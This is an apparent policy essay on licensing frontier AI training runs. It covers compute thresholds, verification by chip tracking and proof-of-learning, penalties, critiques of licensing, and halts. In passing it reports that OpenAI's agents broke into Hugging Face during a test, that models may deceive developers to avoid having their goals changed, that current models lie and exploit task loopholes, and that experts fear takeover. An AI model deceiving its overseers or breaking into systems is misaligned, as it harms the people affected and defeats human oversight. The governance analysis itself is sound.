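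The best evidence comes from the training itself. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks a checkpoint at random, repeats the training from there to the next one, and checks that the results closely match. Repeating a thousandth of the sample run would take the same cluster about two hours. The checkpoints have to connect the random starting values to the finished model, so it would be hard for the developer to leave out a whole stage. Researchers haven't yet made these protocols secure against a determined forger, and even a perfect record of one run doesn't show what the developer did on other chips.

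### Searching for an undeclared run

A regulator would start by looking for the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make the most advanced chips, so governments could record new ones as they leave the factory. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers this much easier than tracing chips that companies have already sold. Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because they may not appear in any sales or financial records.

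Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is now. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to its annual defence bill this month, would address this for exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether a chip had gone somewhere forbidden. This could be an occasional audit or a signal from the chip itself.

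A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says the company told him privately that it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Even if tracking works, it would show the regulator where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

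Data-centre reports can help a regulator find some unregistered or misdeclared runs. But S. 5616, a lapsed bill in the U.S. Congress, would have required reports only from sites capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Sites that large are hard to hide, so the government would have learned little from the reports. A site a tenth as large would not have had to report, although it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

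The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require much more. Governments would register every cluster above 16 H100s, including the chips' serial numbers and connections, and update the register every 90 days. Nobody could move chips without 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find clusters of 10,000 H100s from their power use and physical size. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For comparison, training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out on a city's grid.

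A regulator could also use cloud providers' records to find runs on rented chips. S. 5616 would have required chip sellers and cloud providers to record a customer's name, internet address, location and ultimate owners, but only for foreign customers, so an American start-up could have rented enough chips for a frontier run without this check. A better rule would cover all customers and require providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and alert the regulator as the total approached a threshold. The regulator would have to combine the reports, because no provider knows what its customers rent elsewhere.

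Inspectors can visit a site without any new technology, but they can't watch every site all year. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" audits, which could give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, so a licensing law should allow visits at short notice.

Whistleblowers may be the best way to find small sites, since people have to build them, maintain them and pay their bills. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers breaches of the AI Act. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but legislators removed contractors from the bill, which is a serious omission because contractors do so much of the work in data centres. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and a similar reward would give technicians a strong reason to report what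 they know.

### Sixteen chips for two years

The limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty follows from its cap of 10^24 FLOP. At their full rated speed, 16 of these chips would reach the cap in

10^24 ÷ (16 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 730 days.

Scher and colleagues get the same answer by assuming that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles this rated speed, and average half of the doubled speed. At 40% of the ordinary rate, the run would take five years. Few developers would wait that long for a model that would be obsolete by the time it was finished, so the draft exempts such small clusters and requires larger ones to be in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

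| Hardware, at full rated speed | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 730 days |
| 160 H100s | 73 days |
| 1,600 H100s | 7.3 days |
| 16 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast | 292 days |

The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents because a limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power with each new generation. To stay within the draft's limit, a cluster could contain only six of the faster chips in the table.

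Better training methods are harder to account for. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the limit would have to drop to about five H100s after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research partly so that governments don't end up monitoring home computers.

Training spread over many sites is a more immediate problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 data centres. A regulator looking only for very large data centres would miss all 20. Companies already split training across sites for commercial reasons. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that developers have trained several frontier models across more than one data centre, and that start-ups have trained models of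 up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a run using only clusters too small to register could now exceed the draft treaty's caps, and recommends limiting the clusters' memory as well as their speed.

A run split across several sites would still break the treaty, because the draft's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are, but it would be hard to detect. Barnett suggests governments could also lower the size limit, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. A lower limit would cover many more small owners, and monitoring internet traffic would worry people who have nothing to do with AI. It would be less intrusive to start by tracing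 the funding, since 20 sites working on one model probably have the same funders.

A national licence with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be far easier to enforce than the treaty. Sixteen H100s running at peak speed would need 200 years to reach it. To reach it in one year, a developer would need about 8,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. A regulator could therefore register everyone who owns or rents more than 1,000 H100-equivalents across all sites. That cutoff is well below what a developer would need, yet most universities would not have to register.

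### Chips that enforce the licence

A regulator could skip much of this searching if chips could provide evidence of how they were used. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, describes two methods that would suit a licensing system. With attested training, the hardware produces cryptographic proof that a model came from particular code, data and computation. With a metered licence, a chip can perform only a set number of operations before it needs new permission.

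A metered licence would work with the staged approvals described earlier. If the licensing office approved the first 10^26 FLOP of the sample run, each of the 100,000 chips would receive an allowance of 10^21 operations. A chip that used up its allowance would stop or slow down until the office sent a new digitally signed licence. In one design, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance.

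*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the maturity of these and other methods in April 2026:

| Method | Maturity |
|---|---|
| Cloud records, power monitoring, inspections | Usable now |
| Timed signals to locate chips | Near-term, if done in software |
| Attested training | Needs research and development |
| Metered licences that expire | Needs research and development |
| Runs that start only with several parties' digital signatures | Speculative, with no prototype |

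Aguirre is more optimistic, and argues that current chips already have the hardware for a first version. This is partly true, since the H100 can count its own operations and has a protected area for confidential work. But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, so an owner who controls the chip's built-in software could interfere with them. The protected area also didn't yet work across many chips at once, as a frontier run requires. These features might be good enough for a cooperative American company, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them.

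Stronger versions would take chipmakers an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. Scher and colleagues hope engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where those chips were. A law passed in 2027 should therefore rely on records and inspectors at first. It should also provide for failures at the licensing office, because an expired licence or a successful hack could shut down AI services at hospitals and banks along with a forbidden run.

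### Who would fear which penalty?

| Penalty | Large firm | Individual | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily fine | Weak | Weak, since the employer pays | Weak without local assets |
| Fine based on turnover | Strong | Weak | Strong if it sells in the country |
| Loss of the licence, or a ban on using the model | Strong | Moderate | Strong if it sells in the country |
| Prison | Moderate, through its executives | Strong | Weak unless they travel |
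| Loss of access to chips and cloud services | Strong | Weak | Strong unless it has other suppliers |

Even a daily fine can total less than the cost of the training run. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, enforced by the federal government and by states that opt in, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). One violation lasting all 88 days of the sample run could therefore bring a fine of up to $88 million, while the run itself would cost about $300 million at MIRI's rate. California could fine a developer at most $1 million for a single violation, or about 0.3% of the run's cost. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $600 million for a company with turnover of $20 billion.

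A fine also has to make up for the chance of escaping it. If hiding a run would gain a company $500 million and it expects to be caught half the time, the fine must exceed $1 billion, or $5 billion if it expects to be caught one time in ten. A start-up with $400 million left in the bank couldn't pay either fine, so the larger one wouldn't deter it any more than the smaller. A ban on using or selling the model would work better, because it removes the reason for hiding the run.

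S. 5616 reserved prison for individuals who knowingly released a forbidden model. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* that Sanders's office compares the 20-year maximum sentence in his bill to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Better detection may matter more than longer sentences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of punishment.

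A licensing law could make misdeclaration risky for executives by requiring one of them to sign each filing, since knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. This requirement would not cover executives who never file, so the law should make deliberate failure to register a separate offence.

Aguirre would add strict liability for the most dangerous systems, so developers would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. He would also add personal criminal liability in some cases. Developers could avoid the strict standard by proving that their system was safe enough. Congress could pass such a law quickly because it needs no detailed technical rules. But no company could pay for a catastrophe, and Aguirre regards liability as a stopgap until regulators are in place.

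Foreign developers are the hardest to deter. The EU can exclude a company from its market, but that matters little if the company gives its weights away. The US can cut off chips and cloud services, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that US export controls have been "mostly successful", despite some resale through third countries. A domestic regulator has almost no leverage over a developer that already has enough chips and a government willing to protect it. Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty's members start with diplomacy and sanctions, and disrupt the project if those fail.

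## Is licensing too much control, or too little?

Some critics think licensing would slow useful research and protect the largest companies. Others think officials would end up approving systems that nobody knows how to make safe. The first group has a strong case against licensing small and medium-sized models, but a much weaker one against licensing the few largest runs. The second group may be right about superintelligence, but halting development would require most of the same inspectors, records and powers as licensing. A country can control only its own developers, which is a problem for both groups because foreign developers are just months behind.

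### The price of waiting

ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, called the Sanders-Casar bill "a profound mistake" when its sponsors announced it in September. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. He thinks these benefits are already tangible and many of the worst risks are speculative, so he wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

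Castro was arguing against a ban, and a licence that let most training runs go ahead would sacrifice much less. Loss of control is also harder to call speculative after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, although a break-in is much less serious than a catastrophe.

The cost of delay can still be large. At MIRI's price for computation, the sample run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $300 million over 88 days, or $3.4 million a day. If the cluster stood idle during a 60-day review, the developer would lose

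60 × $3.4 million ≈ $205 million,

which is two-thirds of the cost of the run. In practice, the developer could use the chips to serve customers, or apply while an earlier run was still going. The real loss would be the delay to the new model.

Paperwork would probably cost much less, though the figures are uncertain. The Center for AI Policy published a cost estimate for its 2025 model bill, but no government has run such a system, so any total depends heavily on guesses about how many companies it would cover. For comparison, a paper from AEI, another Washington think tank, describes an estimate for risk assessments under Californian privacy rules that put first-year costs between $89 million and $354 million, depending on the number of businesses covered.

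Licensing would cost the government money too. The California Legislative Analyst's Office examined a proposed state commission that would register AI companies and evaluate planned increases in capability. The state would have to pay for technical experts, investigations, audits and lawyers to defend the commission's decisions. At the federal level, IFP, a think tank that studies innovation, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for its existing tasks but has only $15 million. If a licensing office cost $84 million a year and handled just 30 applications in that time, it could cover its budget with a fee of $2.8 million per application, less than 1% of the cost of the sample run.

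### Could anyone new still compete?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, so thousands of apps would share the same security flaws. They also warned that if many employers used the same hiring software, all of them could reject the same applicant. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, makes a related complaint about a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would have the Department of Energy develop licensing requirements. The foundation expects established developers to cope and start-ups to fare worse.

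Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that governments couldn't enforce a licence for long, because training keeps getting cheaper. Their example was Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, which was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. This objection partly weakens the first one, since a licence that developers can easily ignore won't give anyone much of a monopoly. Both objections could be partly true if honest start-ups obeyed the law and others didn't.

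But a licence for frontier models would not have covered Falcon. At 40% of the A100's peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second, its training took about

384 × 0.4 × (312 × 10^12) × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

or a four-hundredth of a 10^26 threshold. The example is a good reason to keep the threshold high.

Research on other industries suggests that licensing hurts newcomers. Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within a set time. A law passed that year required companies to prove that a drug worked and get the agency's explicit approval. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from roughly 40 a year to about 16. The law probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because drug research also became less productive in Britain. In 1990, Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA rules had sharply reduced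 research output at small American drug companies, while the largest lost little and gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

Ariel Stern found a similar burden in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), a study of high-risk medical devices. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about seven months (34%) longer than those that followed, and small firms were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology made little difference to the wait, but approvals became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2023), Parker Rogers examined types of device for which the FDA had loosened its rules. More firms entered the market and innovation increased, especially among small firms, with no measurable rise in serious injuries.

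The evidence from banking is less discouraging. Every new American bank needs a charter, yet well over 100 opened each year before the 2008 financial crisis. Afterwards the number fell almost to zero, and many people blamed new regulation. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in 2016 that at least 75% of the fall would have happened anyway, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable.

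These studies give critics good reason to expect that a licence would hurt small AI developers more than large ones. But they can't show how large the effect would be at the frontier, where the price of chips already keeps almost everyone out. A start-up that can spend $300 million on one run can afford lawyers, but it may not survive a seven-month wait. Stern's result suggests that publishing the requirements before the first company applies would be an inexpensive remedy.

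### Capture and open models

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made the broadest early case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that staff at a few licensed companies would have the full models while everyone else had restricted versions, and that no society could safely sustain that difference if AI became extremely powerful. He expected people who wanted power to seek jobs at those companies or on the licensing board, which might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

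The fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, had an obvious basis in 2023. Brookings recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for an agency to license AI work above a certain scale. Kapoor and Narayanan saw this kind of lobbying as capture already under way.

Yet companies can also capture weaker rules. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would leave the government unable to block a release, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the blueprint appeared the same week Altman met congressional leaders. It would also write state transparency laws into federal law and stop states from going further. Companies still have more to gain from influencing a licensing board than an office that collects reports, because a board can keep their rivals out. That is a good argument for fixed requirements and published reasons,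 which leave officials less room for favours.

Howard would regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. He argued that a model can't harm anyone until somebody uses it, so the law should focus on risky applications and connections to sensitive infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in exposes a gap in this approach. The agents were taking their developer's own test, so a rule for hospitals or power stations would not have applied to them. Howard's worry about staff with full access to powerful models is one of the better reasons to license internal use.

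His defence of open models is harder to answer. Outside experts can study a model thoroughly only if they have its weights, and open-source software has shown how much large numbers of independent reviewers can find. A strict licence would probably require the developer to monitor customers and withdraw the model after a serious incident. A developer can do neither after publishing the weights, so the top tier would in practice allow only closed models. A regulator could reduce the loss of outside scrutiny by permitting publication after closed models of similar ability had been in wide use for, say, six months without serious harm.

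Few universities could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, so requiring a licence at that level would rarely stop them from training anything. They would instead struggle to get enough access to licensed models to study them. The licence could require developers to let approved researchers fine-tune a model and examine its internal workings on the developer's servers. With MIRI's threshold of 10^22 FLOP, however, many university groups would need approval for their own experiments.

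### Judging what nobody can measure

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Researchers disagree about which properties should worry them. Some experiments suggest that a model may deceive its developers to avoid having its goals changed, but researchers dispute whether models would do this outside the laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that, for now, regulation should mainly serve to gather evidence.

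Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), reach a similar conclusion about copying drug regulation. The FDA requires certain experiments and then bases its decision on the results. This approach works less well when officials can't easily define the product, and when nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm.

A licensing office could judge the precautions around a training run, but it could only guess about the model itself. A guess backed by good precautions may be enough for a moderately more capable chatbot, but MIRI believes it would not be enough for a superintelligence.

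### The argument for a halt

Scher and colleagues name licensing among the alternatives to their treaty and reject it. They note that engineers can't give a model a chosen aim by writing it into the code or setting the parameters by hand. Developers have only partly succeeded in stopping current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align such a system with human values.

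If they are right, approval would give false assurance. Suppose that one in ten proposed systems would cause a catastrophe, and that officials approve every safe system but also half of the dangerous ones. The chance that an approved system is dangerous is then

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%.

If officials caught nine in ten dangerous systems, their review would remove most of the risk. The remaining risk, about 1.1%, would still be far higher than people accept from a nuclear plant.

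Scher and colleagues would stop development, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed on which methods work. They admit that people would lose useful technology and that governments could abuse the monitoring. But they think the current course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

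Some people outside MIRI also want development to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the present race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he likens Anthropic's recent promises to slowing to 85 kilometres an hour.

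Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, disputes the premise. In a passage Lifland quotes, he says he believes companies can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Companies also hope AI will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on. This disagreement is unresolved, and whether a licence for the most advanced systems makes sense largely depends on it.

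### Could a licence become a halt?

A licensing law doesn't require officials to approve any application. If the applicant has to show that a superintelligence would be safe, and nobody knows how to show it, the correct decision is to refuse. The top tier then works as a halt until someone learns how. MIRI's treaty itself includes a licensing system for runs below its cap.

MIRI also expects governments to tighten their rules in stages. Its *Summary* of the treaty describes how the United States and China could first track chips and AI research at home, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. A government that already registers runs knows where the large clusters are, has trained inspectors, and has practised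 ordering a developer to stop. Without these, a legislature could vote for a halt but be unable to tell whether companies had obeyed.

People who want an immediate halt can reasonably reply that the stages may take too long. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive inspections. On Christiano's timeline, Congress would barely have time to pass a law and hire the staff. An office that had approved dozens of profitable runs might also find it very hard to refuse the next one.

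Licensing is good preparation for a halt only if the statute specifies in advance when the rules will tighten. For instance, the statute could suspend all new approvals in the top tier once outside tests showed that AI could do most AI research unaided, and require a legislative vote to resume them. Officials would then need political support to restart development rather than to stop it.

### Four alternatives to a licence

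| Approach | Can anyone stop a run before it does harm? | What someone has to judge | Effect on newcomers | If other countries don't join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks with audits | Only with a separate emergency power | Whether the developer follows its framework | Moderate cost | Domestic developers are still safer |
| Liability | No, though the fear of lawsuits may deter it | Who caused the harm, and sometimes whether they were careless | Little cost until something goes wrong | Victims may be unable to sue foreign developers |
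| Voluntary pacing | Only the developer | Whether the developer is ready to continue | None | Companies that slow down lose ground |
| Moratorium | Yes | Whether the run is over the limit | Nobody can enter the frontier | Rivals catch up within months |
| Tiered licence | Yes | Whether the plan and test results are good enough | High cost in the top tier, none below the threshold | Domestic developers are safer but may lose ground |

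Published frameworks have the most political support. CSIS finds them in the laws of California and New York and in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Their main weakness is that a developer can write itself an easy framework and follow it perfectly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would fix this by making frameworks meet federal standards. Under the plan, the government would also examine developers itself and eventually assign their auditors, and developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research.

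ARI's plan would achieve much of what a licence does without making every developer wait for permission. If the government also had an emergency power to stop a run, the main remaining difference would be that officials would have to notice the danger and intervene, whereas under a licence the developer must persuade them before the run begins. Noticing and intervening in time is harder if officials have few staff and the run lasts only a month.

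Liability would interfere least with research. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025) is a draft bill that combines disclosure with ordinary tort law and adds a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Rogers's study of medical devices offers some support. Injuries from some types of device fell after the FDA loosened its rules, perhaps because manufacturers became easier to sue and took more care.

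That incentive weakens when the possible harm far exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a start-up worth $700 million trains a model that kills a million people. At $13 million per death, the loss is $13 trillion, more than 18,000 times what the start-up could pay. Liability works well for preventing ordinary accidents, but it gives companies far too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

### What a six-week delay achieves

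In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work and that its current models remain available.

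The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is believable, because other companies are still training, Anthropic is still running smaller experiments, and its existing models can still help with research. But the estimate leaves out some of the benefit. If the extra six weeks prevent a foreign government from stealing the weights, the delay is worth far more than three days.

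The waiting period that Amodei proposes before companies use each new model for research would probably do more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Even the longer wait would therefore fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

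Companies have a strong reason not to go further alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, but neither that pause nor Anthropic's delay required other companies to do the same. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

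Outsiders also can't easily tell what a company has given up. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't believe an earlier call from Anthropic for a coordinated slowdown was genuine. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed temporary slowdowns in an interview with Fortune (2026), but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei wants compulsory rules too, and his proposals for legislation include audits and outside evaluators with the same access as employees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A register of training runs would at least let the government confirm that a promised delay had happened.

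### Can one country license alone?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Anyone can download these models, so American licensing can't stop their abilities from spreading, even within the United States.

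Suppose American developers produce a new generation of models every six months and licensing adds 30 days to each. After three generations they would be 90 days behind their old schedule, and they would have lost a three-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a developer can prepare its application while it finishes the previous model. Followers may also slow down when leaders do, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

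Three months may also understate the gap in dangerous abilities. Raschka's figure comes from general benchmarks, whereas Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay announcing the delay, in which Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

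One country can therefore use a licence to reduce accidents, theft and reckless internal use at its own laboratories. It can also use the months before others catch up to repair software and strengthen other defences. But it can't hold back a dangerous ability for years. A licence that greatly slowed American developers without making them much safer would waste their lead.

A halt by one country has a worse version of the same problem, and ITIF and MIRI agree on the facts. ITIF says China won't stop just because the United States does, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. ITIF concludes that the United States should keep going, while MIRI concludes that the two countries must stop together.

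Lifland, who thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, proposes that the United States first pause AI research and development, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The plan is a gamble, because the pause would use up part of a short lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. But the idea of a joint pause is at least known in China, where a centre at Fudan University has described a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with checks that each had done so.

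Registration would reduce the lead much less than a pause would, and it would help with the negotiations. If the two governments agreed to notify each other of major training runs, as MIRI suggests for an early stage, Washington would need to know what its own companies were planning, and no federal law currently requires them to report those plans.
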